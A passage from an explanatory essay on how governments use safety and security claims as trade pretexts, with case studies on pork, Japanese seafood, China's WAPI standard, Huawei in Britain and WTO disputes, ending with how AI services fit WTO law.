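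The inspection that reopened the market did not make the pork safe. Inspectors could not find every infected carcass with a microscope, and in 1907 the United States abandoned the method as unreliable. Germany employed up to 100,000 inspectors, most of them part-time, and people still fell ill. Thorough cooking was the only dependable protection, as American officials had argued in the 1880s, and Germany eliminated the disease only by teaching people to eat pork differently. The American certificates still ended the dispute, because they showed that the pork had undergone the inspection Germany had said was missing.

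### Japanese seafood in China

In August 2023 the Tokyo Electric Power Company began releasing treated water into the Pacific from its Fukushima nuclear plant, which an earthquake and tsunami had wrecked in 2011. Water that cools the plant's melted fuel becomes radioactive. Treatment removes most radioactive substances but leaves tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so the company dilutes the water before releasing it. China banned imports of all Japanese seafood on the day the release began, citing the risk of contamination.

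The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had reviewed the plan for two years. In July 2023 it concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. The company's limit for tritium was 1,500 becquerels per litre, against a World Health Organization guideline of 10,000 for drinking water. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.)

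Chinese officials objected that Japan had asked the IAEA to assess a decision Japan had already made, and that water that has touched melted fuel can contain substances that an ordinary nuclear plant does not release. Both points were fair, and the IAEA stated that it was neither recommending nor endorsing Japan's policy. But the concern about other substances justified measuring them, which the monitoring programme did. It does not explain why China banned fish from every part of Japan while its own fleet continued to fish in the north-west Pacific.

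A commercial winner to match the German pig farmers is hard to find. Japanese exporters lost a market that had taken more than a fifth of their seafood, and Chinese importers and restaurants lost a supplier. Other countries have since sold more seafood to China. *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes growing sales of Norwegian salmon and Maltese tuna. Sputnik's *俄農產品出口發展中心：中國五年間魚類和海產品進口額增加約三分之一* (2026) cites figures from a Russian export agency that rank Russia first among China's suppliers in 2025 and leave Japan out of the top ten. Neither source connects these sales to the ban, and since China's seafood imports rose by about a third between 2021 and 2025, many exporters would have done well without the ban. Beijing's gain was mainly political, because the ban gave it something to offer or withhold in its dealings with Tokyo.

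Japan supported its fishing industry, looked for buyers elsewhere and pressed China to lift the ban. In September 2024 the two governments agreed that Chinese scientists would take their own samples under the IAEA's monitoring programme, and that China would gradually resume imports if the results were satisfactory. The samples showed nothing abnormal. In June 2025 China announced that it would accept seafood from all but 10 of Japan's 47 prefectures, and nearly 700 Japanese exporters applied to re-register, according to News Arena India. A first batch of scallops arrived in early November.

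On 7 November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law could justify a military response. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, reacted furiously. Twelve days later it formally notified Japan that it was suspending seafood imports again (Caixin, *China Halts Japanese Seafood Imports Amid Diplomatic Row*, 2025). Jiji Press's *China to Suspend Japanese Fishery Imports Again* (2025) reported, citing informed sources, that China would stop accepting applications to re-register Japanese export facilities. A government that controls registration can stop trade this way without making any new finding about the food.

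China gave several reasons for the suspension. It told Japan through diplomatic channels that the water release needed further monitoring, according to Kyodo sources (The Jakarta Post, *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood amid diplomatic dispute*, 2025). In public, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred to both Japan's promises on product quality and Chinese anger at Takaichi's remarks (Asia News Network, *China halts imports of Japanese aquatic products*, 2025). A ministry representative also said that Japanese seafood "would find no market" under the circumstances (Newser, *It's a Sign Things Are Getting Worse Between China, Japan*, 2025, citing Reuters).

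The timing of China's 2025 halt on Japanese fish imports and the ministry's own comments make the Taiwan dispute a much better explanation than the water. If Chinese shoppers refused to buy Japanese fish, China would not have needed to stop the imports. The call for more monitoring is a safety reason, but China did not point to any new contaminated sample, and its own scientists had been testing the water for a year. The 2023 ban may have reflected real public fear as well as politics.

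The ban was still in place a year later. Johnson and Yoshida (2026), in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*, list it alongside Chinese limits on rare-earth exports to Japan and warnings to tourists. On 6 November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, blamed Japan entirely for the poor relations and complained that it had done nothing to correct its error over Taiwan, according to Sputnik's *日媒：外交关系恶化冲击经济，“中国风险”再凸显* (2026). Japanese exporters cannot resolve that complaint by supplying cleaner fish. *1 Year On, China Maintains Hard-Line Stance against Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported some signs of softening but noted that Beijing still refused talks between the governments. Later that month Takaichi attended a regional summit in China but had no formal meeting with President Xi Jinping (Japan Today, *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*).

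China treated South Korean seafood very differently in the same period. The two governments completed a sanitary agreement around a summit in January 2026, and China admitted South Korean wild-caught seafood from 29 January. In the first half of the year, imports of chilled wild-caught fish through the Rongcheng customs district rose 85% by weight, according to Xinhua's *中 식탁 오르는 한국산 수산물 늘었다...중·한 수산업 협력 확대* (2026), and one recent shipment cleared inspection two hours after docking. Governments often save food agreements for summits, so this does not prove favouritism, but it does suggest that slow inspection was not what kept Japanese fish out.

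### China's wireless security standard

Early Wi-Fi equipment encrypted traffic with a scheme called WEP. In 2001 cryptographers showed that an eavesdropper who recorded enough traffic could work out the key and read everything. In May 2003 China issued two national standards requiring wireless equipment to use a Chinese scheme called WAPI. The standards were to become compulsory on 1 December 2003 (ANSI's *WAPI*, a 2004 presentation at the American standards institute's annual conference).

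The hazard was therefore real, but the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the US-based association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, was already working on a replacement called 802.11i, which it approved in 2004. Nobody outside a small circle in China could say whether WAPI was better, because its cipher, the algorithm that scrambles the data, was secret. It might have been excellent, or it might have contained a weakness known only to its designers. Cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after outsiders have tried for years to break it.

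The secrecy also created the commercial advantage. In December 2003 China named the local companies that foreign manufacturers would have to work with to sell wireless equipment there. Internet News' *New China Security Fragments Wi-Fi Future* counted 11. To get its product approved, a foreign firm would have to cooperate with a possible competitor and perhaps show that competitor the design. Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006) pointed out that Chinese companies also stood to gain abroad if WAPI became a world standard, since they would have a head start and could license the technology.

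Not every foreign company expected to suffer. Netgear, an American maker of Wi-Fi equipment, quickly formed an alliance with Legend, one of the 11 companies, and Netgear's chief executive said supporting WAPI would be little trouble. But the weakness of WEP does not explain why foreign firms needed Chinese partners, because if China had published the cipher, any manufacturer could have built it into its products and sent them to a laboratory for testing.

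American companies first tried to settle the matter in technical talks with Chinese officials, who postponed the deadline to June 2004. In February the wireless industry asked the Bush administration and congressional trade leaders to take a tougher line, as Mark reported in *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI* (2004). Intel and Broadcom, which made many of the world's Wi-Fi chips, said they would not develop WAPI products. On 21 April, after a day of trade talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to delay the requirement indefinitely, according to eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004).

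China then tried to make WAPI an international standard through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where 802.11i was also a candidate. ISO moved WAPI to a slower track while 802.11i stayed on the fast one. China's delegation walked out of a meeting in Germany in February 2005, accusing ISO of favouring the American-backed 802.11i, EE Times reported. The Chinese side blamed "international monopoly forces", according to China Daily (2005).

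In the March 2006 vote, only 22% of ISO's voting members supported WAPI, while 86% supported 802.11i. InformationWeek reported that the lack of openness about WAPI's security was a major concern among members. China had published the cipher only that January, when voting was well under way. It walked out of another meeting in June, and a Chinese standards group said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had broken ISO's rules (Grimes, *More WiFi*, 2006).

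The complaint about procedure had some basis. Vumetric's *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol* (2006) reports that, according to a member of the IEEE's working group, the group had developed every previous proposal to ISO in this field. ISO was thus used to approving the work of one US-based association, and an outsider could expect a difficult reception. But WAPI's sponsors made their position much worse by asking foreign experts to vote for a cipher that those experts had not had time to study.

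WAPI survived in China, where from 2009 regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Foreign manufacturers, including Apple, complied. Cryptographers have found no practical attack on the full version of WAPI's cipher, and in 2021 ISO added it to one of its encryption standards. The secrecy around the cipher in 2003 probably hid no weakness, so the secrecy looks more like a way of controlling who could build the equipment.

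### Huawei in Britain

The Chinese company Huawei is one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment, and British operators had used its products since the early 2000s. Critics feared that the Chinese government could order Huawei to spy on calls and data or shut down a network. Poor engineering could let any skilled attacker do the same.

Britain chose to inspect Huawei's equipment instead of banning it. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre and gave it access to the company's source code. The staff, 38 of them by the end of 2018, needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They looked for weaknesses and reported them to the network operators, Huawei and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

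An Oversight Board, set up in 2014, reported every year to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair, with other members from government and the telecoms industry. Because Huawei owned the centre, the board also had Ernst & Young audit each year whether the centre could work independently of the company's headquarters. The fifth audit found no serious problem.

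For some years the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* first lowered the verdict to "limited assurance", for 2017–18, because the centre's work had exposed new problems.

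The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* described those problems in unusual detail. HCSEC found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, in one release of the software for a 4G base station. The copies came from four different versions. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. About 11% of direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe versions, which can let an attacker take over a program. Some lines of code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one. The board thought developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

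HCSEC also could not show, on any useful scale, that the source code it had read matched the software in British networks. Computers run binaries, which other software builds from source code, and Huawei's build process was too disorganised for HCSEC to link the two. Even a perfect review of the source code would have left some doubt about what the equipment was running.

The board's members, including Huawei's executive, agreed the report unanimously. The report also recorded the NCSC's view that the defects were not the result of Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors" (secret ways in). This overstated the findings, because the NCSC had given its opinion only on where the known defects came from, and nobody could rule out a backdoor in binaries that HCSEC could not match to their source code.

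American officials, who wanted allies to exclude Huawei, could use the report as well. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the report the most detailed public expression of concern by any government and wrote that it bolstered American arguments. The report was good evidence that Huawei's software was bad, but weaker evidence that Huawei was worse than its competitors, because Britain did not publish a comparable inspection of equipment from Ericsson of Sweden or Nokia of Finland.

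Those two companies had the most to gain commercially from Huawei's exclusion. The United States had no equally large maker of mobile networks, but it was in a trade war with China. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on a list of companies that American firms could not supply without a licence. About a week later President Trump called Huawei very dangerous from a security and military standpoint, but also suggested that a trade deal with China might include the company. A deal could in principle have contained security conditions, such as stricter inspection. But trade concessions such as buying more American soybeans would not have made the equipment safer, and Trump's suggestion made it easier for Beijing to argue that the security case was a bargaining tool.

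Huawei responded to the British findings mainly by promising to spend $2 billion over five years on overhauling its software engineering. The board welcomed the money but said it had seen no detailed plan. The NCSC had first demanded better control of software versions in 2010. When HCSEC described many of the same problems in 2016, Huawei rejected the findings. The board therefore asked for sustained improvement over several versions and products before it would raise its level of assurance.

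In January 2020 the British government nonetheless decided to let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G networks. It excluded the company from the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35%. The decision followed from how the NCSC understood the risk. According to the 2019 report, limited assurance was possible because HCSEC knew the existing defects fairly well and the operators' network designs made those defects harder to exploit.

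That reasoning depended on Huawei continuing to build its equipment in familiar ways. In May 2020 the United States changed its export rules so that chipmakers anywhere in the world needed a licence to use American technology to make chips Huawei had designed. Huawei would have to find other chips and redesign its products around them. The NCSC reviewed the change and advised that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk from future equipment. The board had already warned in 2019 that products new to Britain would be harder to assess.

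On 14 July 2020 the UK government announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and would have to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that their 2020 restrictions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. HCSEC had not found anything worse before the announcement. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported later that year that progress was limited but that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before.

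Besides the American rule, the government faced political pressure. Washington had lobbied hard for a ban, and dozens of Conservative members of parliament had rebelled against the January decision. The ministers' technical reason was still sound, because HCSEC's knowledge of the old equipment would be much less useful for a redesigned product. But the United States had created that problem with an export control aimed at Huawei's supply of chips, which then became a safety argument for excluding the company from Britain.

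### When inspection made a difference

The existence of a hazard did not show whether a restriction was honest or opportunistic. American pigs carried trichinae, WEP was insecure, Huawei's software had many defects, and the water at Fukushima was radioactive, though the IAEA judged that releasing it would do negligible harm. In each case the restriction also offered somebody a commercial or political benefit. Inspectors could narrow the disagreement about the hazard, but their work opened a market only when the buying government was willing to base its decision on the results.

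In 1891 Germany accepted American microscope inspections of pork, partly because of its interests in the sugar trade, even though the microscope was a poor test for parasites. China had much better evidence about Japanese seafood, including samples taken by its own scientists. It resumed some imports on the basis of that evidence in June 2025, then disregarded the evidence and halted them again in November without announcing any change in the measurements. The quality of an inspection is therefore a poor guide to whether it will settle a dispute. Exporters need to know which results the importing country will accept, and need some reason to think it will keep accepting them.

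WAPI never reached this stage because its cipher was secret. Foreign governments could not have inspected the cipher even if they had been willing to accept it, so American trade pressure and then votes decided the dispute. The United States could threaten China's access to chips and markets. Japan has had no comparable leverage over Beijing, which may be one reason the seafood ban has lasted.

Britain could not rely on inspection alone, even though it was willing to act on bad results as well as good ones. HCSEC could find an outdated copy of OpenSSL, but it could not predict what the Chinese government might order Huawei to do, or stop a third country from changing the product by cutting off Huawei's supply of parts.

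These four disputes are well known because ministers and presidents got involved. Regulators approve large amounts of meat, fish and radio equipment every day after routine tests, and hardly anyone outside the trade notices. The disputes therefore probably make inspection look less effective than it usually is, though they better reflect how it works between governments that are already rivals.

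## How can a real safety measure be told from a pretext?

Governments seldom admit that a safety rule has another purpose, and the officials behind a single rule may want it for different reasons. Outsiders therefore have to judge a rule by the evidence for it, the products it covers, and how the government applies it. Five questions help, and four of them resemble tests in WTO law. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) governs food safety and measures against animal and plant diseases. Its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) governs technical regulations for other products.

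| Question | Provisions | What WTO law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does a risk assessment support the measure? | SPS 5.1, 5.7 | Base the measure on an assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, act provisionally and look for more. |
| Do domestic products with the same risk get the same treatment? | TBT 2.1, SPS 5.5 | Treat imports no less favourably than like domestic products. Avoid arbitrary differences in protection that lead to discrimination or disguised trade barriers. |
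| Would a milder measure do? | TBT 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, SPS 5.6 | Restrict trade no more than necessary. Start from international standards unless they would not work. Prefer performance requirements to design requirements where appropriate. |
| Does the restriction end when the defect is fixed? | TBT 2.3, SPS 5.7 | Drop a regulation once its reason has gone. Review provisional measures within a reasonable time. |
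| Will the government lift it in return for an unrelated concession? | None directly | |

Both agreements build on Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article XX lets a country depart from the GATT's ordinary rules for aims such as protecting health. Its opening clause forbids applying such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to "a disguised restriction on international trade". A ban with a sound purpose can therefore fail because of how officials apply it.

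### What the answers can prove

A sign is evidence of a pretext only if it appears more often with pretexts than with honest measures. Honest and pretextual bans are both often issued without a prior risk assessment. A regulator who learns that a battery has killed people may ban its sale the same day. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows governments to act this quickly on food safety, provided that they then seek better evidence. A government's conduct over the following year is therefore more informative than its conduct on the first day. Even a risk assessment may prove little, because a ministry can commission one to support a decision it has already made, or cite a sound study of a hazard that its measure does nothing to reduce.

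The best evidence is usually how a regulator treats similar domestic products, because outsiders can check this without knowing anyone's motives. But a regulator can have honest reasons for treating them differently, such as being able to visit domestic factories but not foreign ones. A rule that applies equally to everyone can also be a pretext. For example, the steel-case requirement for home batteries would apply to every manufacturer but burden only the foreign one.

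Under the SPS Agreement, a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it is reasonably available, achieves the level of protection the importing country has chosen, and restricts trade significantly less. A warning label that prevents half of all poisonings therefore does not qualify as an alternative to a ban that prevents all of them. Since each country sets its own level of protection, a government that declares zero tolerance can rule out nearly every alternative. A critic can then ask whether the government tolerates the same risk in domestic products.

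Articles 2.4 and 2.8 of the TBT Agreement suggest two further signs of a pretext: the measure departs from an international standard, or it prescribes a design where a performance requirement would work. The EU's hushkit regulation did both. Neither sign is conclusive, because an international standard may be weak or out of date, and some hazards are hard to measure.

A government worried about a defect should be able to say what would remove the worry. If it adds a new condition every time the exporter meets the old one, the defect probably isn't the real reason. This test works badly when the hazard is the supplier itself, as Huawei's critics alleged, because repairing the equipment doesn't change which government has power over the company. Lifting a ban also doesn't prove that safety was the real reason for it. China readmitted Japanese seafood, then halted it again during a quarrel over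 Taiwan.

The strongest sign of a pretext is an offer to lift a safety measure in return for something that does not affect the hazard. It suggests that whoever made the offer values the concession more than the protection. But that person may be a president, while the engineers who proposed the measure may have been sincere, and the hazard may be real. The offer may also reflect governments' preference for settling several disputes at once, as Germany and the United States did with pork and sugar in 1891. None of the WTO provisions in the table forbids such an offer, but a complaining country could cite it as evidence of a disguised restriction.

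### Beef treated with hormones

In the 1980s the European Communities, now the EU, banned the use of growth hormones in cattle and imports of meat from treated animals. Many American and Canadian farmers used these hormones, and their governments challenged the ban at the WTO. A panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, ruled against the Europeans, who appealed. In January 1998 the WTO Appellate Body agreed that the ban did not rest on a risk assessment and so broke Article 5.1.

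The scientific reports that the Europeans cited undercut their case. Most of those on growth promotion, including reports from 1988 and 1989 by an international expert committee on food additives, found the hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Other studies, such as those published in 1987 by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones but did not assess residues in meat from treated cattle, which was the risk the ban was supposed to address.

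The Appellate Body said that a risk assessment need not show any minimum size of risk, and that a government may act in good faith on the views of a qualified minority of scientists, especially when lives are at stake. A government may also rely on an assessment made by another country or an international organisation. One expert, Dr Lucier, had put the risk at between zero and one in a million. The Appellate Body gave his opinion little weight because it did not come from research on residues in this kind of meat.

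The panel had also required proof that European officials took the studies into account when they adopted the ban. The Appellate Body ruled that this requirement was a legal error. An assessment must reasonably support the measure, but it can be written before or after the measure is adopted. Outsiders can still treat the order of events as some evidence of motive.

The Europeans' best argument was about misuse. Even if hormones are safe when used properly, they may be unsafe when farmers misuse them, and inspectors may not be able to detect it. The panel had refused to consider this because it said enforcement problems were not a scientific matter. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the agreement covers risk "in the real world where people live and work and die". But the Europeans had never assessed the danger of misuse. Their closest evidence was a theoretical study from a 1995 conference,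 which did not investigate what was happening on farms or at borders. They might have won with better evidence on this point.

There was even less evidence on one of the hormones, MGA. The Europeans had no assessment of it, and the United States and Canada declined to submit any, saying that the material they knew of was confidential. Exporters who want a decision based on science weaken their position when they withhold evidence.

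The panel had gone further and found disguised protectionism under Article 5.5. It compared the hormone ban with European rules on carbadox and olaquindox, two antimicrobial drugs that farmers could mix into piglets' feed to speed their growth. Carbadox is a known carcinogen, yet Europe set no limit on its residues in pork. The panel noted that Europe had a surplus of beef, and that fewer European cattle had received hormones before the ban than American or Canadian ones.

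The Appellate Body agreed that Europe had no good reason to treat the hormones and the piglet drugs so differently, but it reversed the finding of protectionism. It said that an unjustified difference is a "warning" signal, and that a complaining country must also show that the measure results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The records showed scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs and public anxiety about cancer. Some member states had allowed certain hormones while others had not, so a common market in beef needed a single rule. The ban also applied to European farmers.

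The European ban therefore failed for lack of evidence, although the Appellate Body did not think it was a pretext. In this case, the missing risk assessment was not proof of bad faith.

The EU kept the ban after losing the case. In July 1999 the United States and Canada retaliated by suspending trade concessions worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The EU then revised its measure and challenged the continuing sanctions. The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008) reports that the Appellate Body overturned the panel's findings against both the new measure and the sanctions, so neither side clearly won. In a 2009 compromise, the EU opened a duty-free quota for beef raised without hormones, and the United States reduced its sanctions. The ban was still in force when Johnson and Hanrahan (2012) reviewed the case for the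 US Congress in *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*.

### Clove cigarettes

A US law of June 2009 banned cigarettes with flavours that attract young people, such as fruit, chocolate and clove, but exempted menthol. *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*, from the American Society of International Law, reports that clove cigarettes made up 0.1% of the US market and came mostly from Indonesia, while a quarter of American smokers used menthol cigarettes, most of them made in the United States. Indonesia complained under the TBT Agreement.

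Article 2.1 applies only to "like" products, so the case depended first on whether clove and menthol cigarettes were alike. In its 2012 ruling, the WTO Appellate Body judged this by looking at whether they competed. Both are mainly tobacco with an additive that makes the smoke less harsh, and young people might smoke either. The United States pointed out that adults smoked menthol too, while clove appealed disproportionately to the young. The Appellate Body replied that products can be alike even if they compete in only part of the market.

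Harm to imports does not by itself break Article 2.1, because every technical regulation distinguishes between products and will always disadvantage some foreign firms. The Appellate Body therefore asked whether the harm came only from a legitimate distinction between products, and whether the rule was even-handed in its design and operation. The American law was meant to reduce smoking among the young. Menthol hides the harshness of tobacco just as clove does, so the reason for banning clove cigarettes applied equally to menthol ones.

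The United States defended the exemption by arguing that banning menthol would send millions of smokers into withdrawal, burden the health system, and create a black market. The Appellate Body answered that smokers are addicted to nicotine, which they could still get from ordinary cigarettes. This answers the concern about withdrawal better than the one about smuggling, since someone who likes menthol might buy it illegally even with ordinary cigarettes on sale. But even if the fear of smuggling was sincere, the law did nothing about menthol, which many young smokers used, while it removed a rare foreign flavour.

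The Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* explains that the panel rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban restricted trade more than necessary. A rule can therefore pass the necessity test and still discriminate, as this one did. The Appellate Body added that the United States could ban clove cigarettes if it did so consistently with the agreement, for example by also banning menthol. The United States neither banned menthol nor readmitted cloves. Law360's *US-Indonesia Clove Deal Comes Into Focus As WTO Signs Off* reports that the two governments later settled.

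In both cases the Appellate Body looked mainly at what the measure did. The hormone ban restricted European farmers, whereas the clove ban hardly affected American cigarette makers. This is much of the reason the hormone ban looked like a real safety measure and the clove ban did not.

### When a government claims national security

The TBT Agreement counts national security among the legitimate reasons for a regulation, but a government that relies on it must still show that a milder rule would not be enough. Article XXI of the GATT offers an easier defence. Whatever the rest of the GATT requires, a country may take action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

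The WTO and its predecessor went some seventy years without a ruling on the meaning of Article XXI, the GATT's security exception. Then Ukraine challenged Russia's 2016 restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia barely defended the restrictions themselves, arguing instead that a panel has no power to examine a matter once a country invokes Article XXI. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints much of the panel's April 2019 ruling on that argument.

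The panel had to decide how much the words "it considers" leave to a country's own judgment. They could cover only whether an action is necessary, or also what the country's security interests are, or even whether one of the three circumstances exists. The panel rejected the widest reading because the list of circumstances would limit nothing if each country could decide for itself that an emergency existed. It also cited a 1947 remark by an American delegate who helped to draft the article. He warned that too broad an exception "would permit anything under the sun", and wanted to stop countries from using the exception to protect industries.

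The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict or the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Ordinary political and economic disputes don't qualify. During an emergency, a country may define its own security interests in good faith, but its measures must meet what the panel called "a minimum requirement of plausibility", in a passage quoted in IELP Blog's *The Russia* (2019). Russia's limits on traffic from Ukraine met this requirement. The United Nations General Assembly had condemned Russia's occupation of Crimea, which left little doubt that an emergency existed, and the limits could plausibly have been related to it.

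The plausibility test is easy to meet, because a government that invokes Article XXI during a real crisis does not have to produce a risk assessment, treat domestic and imported products alike or try a milder measure. Other governments disagreed about whether there should be any test. The EU wanted panels to check that a security claim was plausible and made in good faith. China accepted that the panel could review Russia's claim but urged "extreme caution". The United States took a position close to Russia's, arguing that there are no legal criteria by which anyone else could judge a country's view of its own security.

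There is a serious argument for the American position that each country should be the only judge of its own security measures. A government may know of a threat from intelligence that it cannot show to a trade panel, and Article XXI expressly lets it withhold such information. A government that believes its survival is at stake will also ignore an adverse ruling, which would weaken the WTO without making anyone safer. But if each country is the only judge, it can escape any trade rule by describing an economic policy as a security one. Even in good faith, economic and security policy are hard to separate. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1971 that "trade policy is national security policy".

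American duties on steel and aluminium soon tested the panel's approach. The United States had imposed them in 2018, saying that imports were weakening industries it needed for its defence, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged them at the WTO. Jon Johnson explains in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* that the United States described the world's oversupply of steel as an emergency in international relations. The panels rejected this argument in December 2022. They accepted that a country has broad discretion over what is necessary, but only if one of the listed circumstances exists.

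A country needs steel to build warships, and a surge of cheap imports can close its mills wherever the steel comes from. The American argument therefore has some force even against Norway, a NATO ally that posed no military threat. But steel oversupply is a long-running commercial problem. If it counted as an emergency, so would the decline of almost any industry with military customers.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2022) rejected the rulings the day they came out. It said the United States had held for over 70 years that the WTO cannot review national security questions, and that the duties would stay. This account fits poorly with what the American delegate said in 1947. The United States then appealed. The Appellate Body could not hear the case, so the appeal put the rulings on hold indefinitely, as the law firm Wiley noted in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal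 WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. The United States also said it would seek a binding interpretation of Article XXI from the WTO's members.

### WTO appeals in 2026

The WTO's Appellate Body still cannot hear cases because all seven of its seats are vacant. The WTO fills them by consensus, and the United States refuses to let the selection begin. Members have had no guaranteed, binding appeal since 11 December 2019, according to the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). In June 2026 the United States blocked a request from 130 members to start the selection for the 98th time (Kanth, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, 2026). It has since done so for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American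 officials repeated that nobody has addressed their fundamental concerns about how the WTO settles disputes.

WTO dispute panels still function, and on 24 November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on American duties on its goods (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)). But a country that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the ruling then has no binding force. The United States appealed a ruling against some of its tax credits this way in February, at the same meeting where it blocked new appointments to the body for the 95th time (Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The EU, China and other members agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States did not join.

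WTO reform talks go back to 2022, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), and a General Council meeting in autumn 2026 ended without a decision (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). For now, a Chinese company that faces an unfair American safety rule, or an American company that faces an unfair Chinese one, cannot count on an enforceable ruling. The legal tests are still useful to journalists, legislators and negotiators deciding whether to believe a safety claim.

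### AI as a service

The TBT Agreement applies to products, such as chips, or robots and phones with an AI model inside. But many people use AI by sending requests over the internet to a model that runs on the developer's computers, perhaps in another country. Only data crosses the border, so this looks more like a service, which would fall under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A downloaded open-weight model is harder to classify, because WTO members have never agreed whether a digital file is a good or a service.

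The answer matters because countries have fewer obligations under GATS. A country must give foreign suppliers market access and equal treatment with domestic ones only in the sectors it has listed, subject to any limits stated there. Most countries drew up their lists in the 1990s, so lawyers would have to fit AI under older headings such as data processing. GATS also has no equivalent of the SPS duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. A country with no commitment covering AI services can favour its own suppliers without showing that safety requires it.

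GATS generally forbids a country from treating one foreign country's services worse than another's, even in sectors it has not listed. A ban on AI services from China alone, or from the United States alone, would therefore need a defence, most likely the GATS security exception. Weiler and colleagues print the text of that exception beside GATT Article XXI. The wording is nearly the same, including "it considers necessary", so the dispute over who judges a security claim would come up again.

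### False alarms and missed hazards

A government that exaggerates safety risks makes its warnings less useful. Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 foreign products, 100 of which are dangerous, and warns about all 100. How useful its warnings are then depends on how many safe products it also flags.

| | Flags 5% of safe products | Flags 50% of safe products |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 100 | 100 |
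| False alarms | 45 | 450 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 69% | 18% |

The careless regulator catches no more dangerous products than the careful one. Because of its 405 extra false alarms, foreign firms lose sales, and domestic buyers have less choice and pay higher prices. Shops and other governments will also learn to take its warnings less seriously, including the 100 that are right. A regulator that flags a rival's products for commercial reasons would have the same effects even if it never missed a hazard.

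Dismissing the regulator's warnings can do just as much damage. If everyone ignored the careless regulator, all 100 dangerous products would stay on sale. A flagged product has an 18% chance of being dangerous, nearly twice the 10% average, and in this example the products without a warning are all safe. Blocking all 550 flagged products would be worthwhile if one dangerous product did more than 4.5 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one (450 ÷ 100). That could easily be true of a contaminated food or a battery that burns down houses, but it is less likely for a toy that breaks too soon.

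The signs of a pretext can help to sort the warnings, but they are not always reliable. Suppose a sceptical government dismisses every warning issued without a prior risk assessment, and that these include 300 of the 450 false alarms and 30 of the 100 correct warnings. Of the remaining 220 warnings, 32% are correct, compared with 18% before. The policy spares 300 safe products a wrongful ban but lets 30 dangerous ones through, so it reduces total harm only if a dangerous product does less than ten times as much harm as a wrongful ban.

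American officials made this kind of mistake in the 1880s when they denied that American pork had a problem. Similarly, Europe's tolerance of carbadox in pork was a fair argument against the hormone ban, but also a reason to examine carbadox more closely.

Testing is often the cheapest way to limit both errors. In the example, the sceptical government could test the 330 products behind the warnings it was about to dismiss. If the tests were reliable, it would find the 30 dangerous products and still clear the 300 safe ones for sale.

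## Are AI safety and security claims being used against rivals?

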